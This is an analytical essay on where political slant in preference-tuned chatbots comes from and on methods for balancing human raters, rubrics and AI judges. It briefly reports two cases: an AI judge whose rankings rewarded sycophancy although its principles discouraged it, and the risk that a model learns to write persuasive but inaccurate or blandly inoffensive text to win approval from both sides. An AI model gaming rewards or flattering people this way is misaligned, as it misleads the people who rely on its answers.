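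The reward models trained on truthfulness data may have favoured left-leaning statements because their base models had already learned to associate left-leaning language with reliable text, and the training strengthened the association. This seems more plausible than the left-leaning statements being true more often. A difference in accuracy could explain a gap on climate change, where the right-leaning statements may include claims that contradict the science, but the gap on that topic was small. The largest gap in the table was on labour unions, where most disagreements are about values.

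That can be compatible with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models lean further right than tuned ones. A base model's answer to a survey question reflects what people tend to write after such a question, and the internet contains plenty of right-wing opinion. Training on truthfulness may instead draw mainly on which statements sound like a textbook. Nobody has tested this directly on political statements.

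Christian and colleagues provide better evidence that a reward model can keep values from its base model. They trained reward models on identical data, and those built on Llama ranked words about agency (such as "success") higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about communion (such as "friends") higher. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

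Training on more pairs reduced the difference, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to reduce it substantially. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

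If political values behave in the same way, raters may have less influence than the size of a dataset suggests. In the earlier example, only 2,000 of 100,000 pairs were political. The base model's original political associations could survive training on those pairs, and auditors would then attribute the resulting slant to preference training.

But agency and communion don't correspond to left and right. Christian and colleagues also measured five moral values that psychologists have linked to politics. When the prompt asked for something good, the models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In the psychologists' research, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives also value authority, loyalty and sanctity, so each family of models favored a mixture of values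 from both sides. The study supports the general idea that base models matter, but Christian and colleagues go too far when they present pretraining as the answer to the question about political bias that Fulay and colleagues left open.

Tuning can also change a chatbot's political answers for reasons unrelated to politics, as it did in Terry's experiment with sports teams. Auditors who compare a chatbot only with its untuned version may therefore mistake a side effect of tuning for the raters' influence.

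### What would connect slant to the raters?

To show that a model's political slant comes from its raters, an auditor would have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. That requires labels linked to each rater's politics, which developers don't publish. It also requires liberal and conservative raters to judge the same pairs of responses, or random samples from the same set of pairs.

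The auditor could then train several reward models on the same base model with the same number of pairs, and vary only the share of labels from left-leaning raters. If the slant changes in a straight line, the result is

slant = a + b × (s − 0.5)

where s is the left-leaning share of the labels. The number b shows how strongly the mix of raters affects the slant, and a is the slant that remains with a balanced pool.

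As an invented example, suppose the reward model favours left-leaning statements by 0.10 when 20% of the labels come from left-leaning raters, and by 0.22 when 80% do. Then b is 0.12/0.6, or 0.2, and a is 0.16. If 70% of the developer's real labels came from left-leaning raters, the slant would be 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.20. The imbalance among the raters would account for only 0.04 of that, or a fifth. An ordinary audit would report the 0.20 but not how much of it came from the imbalance.

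The remaining 0.16 could come from the base model, the guidelines, the wording of the test statements, or preferences that liberal and conservative raters share. If both groups liked answers that sound scientific, and left-leaning answers sounded scientific more often, balancing the rater pool would not remove the slant, because it wouldn't come from the raters' politics.

Repeating the experiment on a second base model would help separate some of these causes. If the slant changes while the labels stay the same, it can't come from the raters alone. Varying the number of pairs would also help. If preference training affects political values as it did agency and communion, the base model's contribution should shrink as the number of pairs grows, while a consistent lean among the raters should become easier for the reward model to learn. As a control, the auditor could also train a reward model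 on the same pairs with the choices shuffled at random, which would reveal any slant that doesn't depend on the raters' choices.

The auditor would also need to score the model with the same test at every stage, from the base model to the finished chatbot. If the reward model leans left and the chatbot doesn't, later training or the system prompt may have removed the lean. If only the chatbot leans, the search results or the developer's added instructions are more likely causes than the raters. The auditor would also have to know what instructions the raters were given before calling their contribution a leak.

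The straight line is a simplification, but it roughly fits the mixing experiment by Törnberg and colleagues. Because that experiment used simulated raters, an auditor working with real ones should test several mixes between the extremes before relying on the line.

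## What could work better than asking raters to be neutral?

A developer that knows its raters' politics can change who judges, what they see or how it combines their judgements, rather than rely on raters to set their politics aside. Nobody appears to have compared these alternatives with a neutrality instruction on the same pairs of political responses, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as fact-checking and labelling offensive posts.

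### Balancing the pool

A developer can recruit equal numbers of raters from each side, or reweight the data it already has, as pollsters do when a sample doesn't match the public. Each judgement gets the weight

weight = group's share of the target / group's share of the pool

Suppose 70% of a pool leans left and 30% leans right, and the target is an even split. Left-leaning raters' judgements get a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and right-leaning raters' judgements get 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. A thousand ratings then count as 500 from each side.

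The cost is precision, because half of the result now rests on 300 ratings. A standard survey formula gives the number of equally weighted ratings that would carry as much information:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here that is 1,000² / (700 × 0.71² + 300 × 1.67²), or about 840. The loss is modest at 70/30 but grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided.

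| Pool (left/right) | Weights (left/right) | 1,000 ratings are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.71 / 1.67 | 840 |
| 80/20 | 0.63 / 2.50 | 640 |
| 90/10 | 0.56 / 5.00 | 360 |
| 95/5 | 0.53 / 10.00 | 190 |

These figures treat every rating as independent. In a pool of 50 people split 70/30, 15 raters would have half the total weight, and their personal quirks would affect the results more than before.

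Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this kind of weighting in a simulation. The simulation used 3,000 tweets and a population in which half the people were quick to see offence and half were slow. They trained classifiers on labels from pools with too many slow raters. Duplicating the quick raters' labels until the two groups were equally represented made the classifiers' probabilities about as accurate as those from a representative pool.

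Balance may still matter even though yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed between the pools, because small differences in probability can have large effects in preference tuning. In the earlier example, tuning turned a pooled rate of 56% into 92%.

Weighting by party corrects only the party mix. Conservatives who take rating work may be younger or better educated than conservative voters, and counting each of them 1.67 times doesn't change that.

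### Equal halves, the public or the users?

The right mix of raters depends on their role. Coyne sees little reason to weight groups if raters merely apply the designers' judgement. If they speak for a community, the pool should reflect that community.

Stray and colleagues aim for equal approval from the two sides of an issue, whatever their sizes. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should choose fair rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Equal approval also gives a small minority more influence than its numbers would. Stray and colleagues accept that approval in proportion to each side's size may sometimes be better. The two targets are nearly the same when an issue splits a country evenly, but very different when the split is 80/20.

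Matching raters to the chatbot's users can exaggerate the users' political leaning, even if it seems like good customer service. If 60% of users lean left, the tuned model would write the left-slanted answer 77% of the time, by the earlier calculation. The experiment by Törnberg and colleagues also suggests that chatbots tuned to different audiences would diverge.

Party isn't always the right thing to balance. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore still be lopsided on the death penalty. To balance the pool on that issue, the developer would have to ask raters about it directly.

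A nearly balanced pool of raters can also produce a lopsided model, because tuning can magnify even a tiny majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a method that keeps each answer's probability roughly in line with the share of raters who like it best. The method doesn't require knowing which group each rater belongs to, because comparisons between answers limit how large each share can be. If an answer beats some rival in only 30% of comparisons, at most 30% of raters can have it as their favourite. The method also limits how much a group can gain by ranking answers dishonestly.

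Proportional answers are a poor fit for political neutrality, though. A chatbot that matches its raters by giving 70% of users a left-slanted answer and 30% a right-slanted one still gives every user a slanted answer.

### Showing the same pairs to both sides

Instead of weighting raters, a developer can estimate how much each one leans and subtract it. A simple model for a choice between answers A and B is

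log-odds of choosing A = (qA − qB) + lean × (sA − sB)

Here q is the quality that raters of all politics respond to, s is how far left an answer slants, and "lean" is how strongly a rater favours left-slanted answers (negative if they favour right-slanted ones). The developer would train the reward model on q alone. Raters from both sides need to judge the same pairs. Otherwise, an answer could win because most of the raters who saw it shared its slant.

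In the earlier example, left-leaning raters chose the left-slanted answer 65% of the time (log-odds of 0.62), and right-leaning raters chose it 35% of the time (log-odds of −0.62). The midpoint of the two log-odds is zero, so the model gives both answers the same score, regardless of how many raters lean each way.

Now suppose right-leaning raters choose the left-slanted answer 45% of the time, or log-odds of −0.20. The midpoint rises to 0.21, so the model scores the left-slanted answer as better. That answer may actually be better, or both groups may share a mild lean to the left. The model measures the distance between the two groups but doesn't show where neutral is.

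If 2,000 of 100,000 pairs are political, having a second person judge each of those adds only 2% to the labelling work, although it misses political differences in taste on the other 98,000. If several people judge each pair, the developer should keep every judgement rather than just the majority verdict, because Ali and colleagues got better results that way.

Recording raters' politics is harder. Eckman and colleagues warn that collecting and releasing raters' personal characteristics can raise privacy concerns, and European data protection law gives political opinions special protection. Raters may also have reasons to lie. If a company is short of conservatives and gives them more work, some liberals will call themselves conservative.

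Suppose a fifth of the raters in the 70/30 pool who say they lean right actually lean left. After weighting, the pool would look evenly split but would really be 60/40. With the raters' lean at full strength, the tuned model would still write the left-slanted answer 77% of the time. An outside firm could ask raters about their lean in confidence and give the developer only a group code, which would reduce the privacy risk and perhaps the temptation to lie.

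Another option is to infer raters' views from their choices. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does this. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that this estimate closely tracks political ideology. Raters can't misstate their party because they aren't asked for it, but the company ends up with a political profile that they didn't volunteer. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X represents each viewpoint with a single number, which would capture little of a disagreement that cuts across the main political divide.

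Removing raters with strong political views could backfire. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* argues that the wish to help one's side and the wish to be accurate operate separately, so more political people may often be more accurate.

### Hiding party names and sources

A developer could remove signs of party from an answer before showing it to raters, who can't favour a party they can't identify. For example, it could change "the Republican plan" to "the plan" and "according to Fox News" to "according to a news report".

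The benefit is hard to predict. In the Austrian experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer and the larger one by van der Velden and colleagues, the effect of a party's name depended on the party and the topic. Tappin and Mckay (2026) note in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that party cues influence opinion much more in some contexts than in others.

Party names also need to be hidden from AI judges. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment with language models and found that party names influenced the models too.

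Hiding sources also removes useful information. A rater with a few minutes to judge a crime statistic may have only its source to judge it by, and without that may choose the answer that sounds more confident. A developer can't hide every political cue either. The phrase "death tax" is itself a cue, and an answer about what the Republicans have proposed makes no sense without their name.

### Scoring against a rubric

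A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with a list of narrower questions, and the developer decides how much each one counts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 items, of which they used 89. A language model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + ...

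The team estimated the starting weights from AI models' rankings of answers. These weights are easy to read and change, unlike the inner workings of an ordinary reward model.

Two of the items measure how fully an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, respectively. When the team raised the weight of one item and lowered the other's by the same amount, three language models moved towards the favoured side, even on subjects left out of training, such as abortion and guns.

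The team also fitted a stricter version, in which desirable behaviour could never lower the reward and undesirable behaviour could never raise it. They left the two political-argument items unconstrained, which is reasonable because making a conservative argument is neither good nor bad in itself. However, a political lean in the preference data could still affect those two weights.

A developer could close this gap by making the two weights equal. Suppose an answer is scored on two items, one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, and gets 1 on an item if it develops those arguments and 0 if it doesn't. If raters' choices produce a weight of 0.3 for the left item and 0.1 for the right, an answer that argues only for the left gets a total score 0.2 higher than one that argues only for the right. If the developer sets both weights to 0.2, the two one-sided answers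 get the same total, and an answer that develops both sides gets twice as much.

Equal weights matter because the team's best result on biased labels may not carry over to politics. They altered preference labels to favour stereotyped job recommendations, such as steering women towards jobs that mostly women do. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the language models trained with them, while rubric-based ones passed on very little. The rubric had an item for treating men and women differently but none for which sex benefited, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype. It could learn a political bias more easily, because the political items do record which side benefits.

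A political lean could also enter through other rubric items. Increasing the reward for helpfulness made some of the models' answers more liberal, and a model that scores accuracy may favor one side's sources. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't directly control anything the rubric leaves out.

### Rewarding answers that both sides approve

Community Notes doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of its formula:

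rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The constant μ (mu) is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only if people with different viewpoints like it. The next table compares two invented notes in a 70/30 pool. For simplicity, the last column gives the midpoint between the two sides.

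| Note | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Whole pool | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 30% | 72% | 60% |
| Broadly acceptable | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A plain average favours the partisan note, and the midpoint favours the other one.

Li, De and colleagues propose training language models on this kind of score. A reward model would predict how various types of people would rate a text, and the developer would reward texts predicted to be rated helpful across viewpoints. They also warn that a model might learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, or settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

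Their paper doesn't test the proposal, but Li and Bakker's field trial shows how AI-written text fares under such a system. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI system published 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher in the same analysis, so the claim that AI notes did better across the spectrum depends mostly on ratings from left-leaning and neutral raters.

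Broad agreement is also rare, and only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones reached the status that makes a note public. The AI rate was lower partly because AI notes tended to appear later and collect fewer ratings. A developer that kept only answers with such broad support might discard most of its data, so it would do better to use the score as a reward than as a cutoff.

Chatbot answers may be easier to agree on than fact-checks. On all 20 issues that Stray and colleagues studied, at least one answer scored above 0.60 out of 1 with both sides. On average, people approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than an answer on their own side, but the gap was much larger on some issues. It was 26 points among conservatives on abortion and 14 among liberals on cutting police budgets.

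### Replacing raters with a model

If a language model compares the answers using written principles, human raters' politics no longer affect the comparison. But the model's own slant and the choices of whoever wrote the principles do. Because a single AI judge makes every comparison, its slant never averages out. However, the developer can test it thoroughly, for instance by swapping the parties in thousands of pairs and checking whether its verdicts change.

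There is some evidence that models with different slants can recognise partisanship about equally well. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compares five models' ratings of 250 news segments with human ratings. Scores from versions of Grok, GPT and Gemini each accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human scores, even though earlier research had reported that these models differed in political bias. But a model could match the human pattern this closely and still place every segment a little too far to the left. Recognising partisanship is also a different task from deciding which answer is better.

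Written principles don't fully control the judge either. Gaebler and colleagues asked Google's Gemma to rank answers by how well they followed Claude's principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. The weights they estimated from its rankings still rewarded sycophancy.

Even so, training with an AI judge can produce large changes. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues had a judge place each answer on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and gave the highest reward to answers at the midpoint. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that noncommittal answers couldn't earn much. After training on about 1,000 prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model's score for treating the two sides alike rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score on political requests rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

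A different AI model did the final scoring, so the trained model hadn't merely learned to produce answers that the AI judge used in its training would score highly. But the examples at either end determine where the middle is. If the left-leaning example is moderate and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint will lean right.

### Can balance reward false claims?

The objection that one side may be wrong applies to every form of political balance, not just equal approval. If many people on one side believe something false, an answer that corrects them will lose their approval, and training will favour answers that don't correct the error. Some participants in the study by Stray and colleagues made a similar complaint. One wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that there were not two sides to consider.

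Stray and colleagues reply that their definition applies to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. This helps with clear cases, but as they acknowledge, facts and values are hard to separate in most political disputes, so somebody still has to decide which parts of an answer are open to disagreement.

Stray and colleagues also expect balance to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. That is plausible when those people know enough to spot the errors, but the researchers leave it as a question for future research.

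The best evidence that political balance and accuracy are compatible comes from fact-checking. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from the headline and opening lines. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals' ratings matched one another.

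Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, a later study, was less favourable. It reports that no way of combining ordinary people's judgements matched a single professional. But the best methods scored 68% against the professional's 69.4%, so the two studies disagree less than that conclusion suggests.

Allen and colleagues also found that people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers. Giving both parties equal weight could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, unless the fact-checkers lean left, as some of their critics believe.

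Averaging a balanced group's judgements can give a different result from requiring approval from both sides. Suppose 95% of the left and 45% of the right accept a true statement. The average is 70%, so the group gets it right. A rule that requires 60% approval on each side would reject the statement. The fact-checking studies support averaging, but provide little evidence on requiring approval from both sides.

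A developer can avoid much of the problem by judging accuracy separately from fairness. Coyne recommends splitting rating tasks into parts and choosing suitable raters for each. Experts could check an answer's factual claims, and raters from both political sides could then judge whether the accurate answers treat their views fairly. An answer with a serious factual error would earn no reward, however many people liked it. The developer would still have to choose the experts, and people who distrust those experts will see the choice as political.
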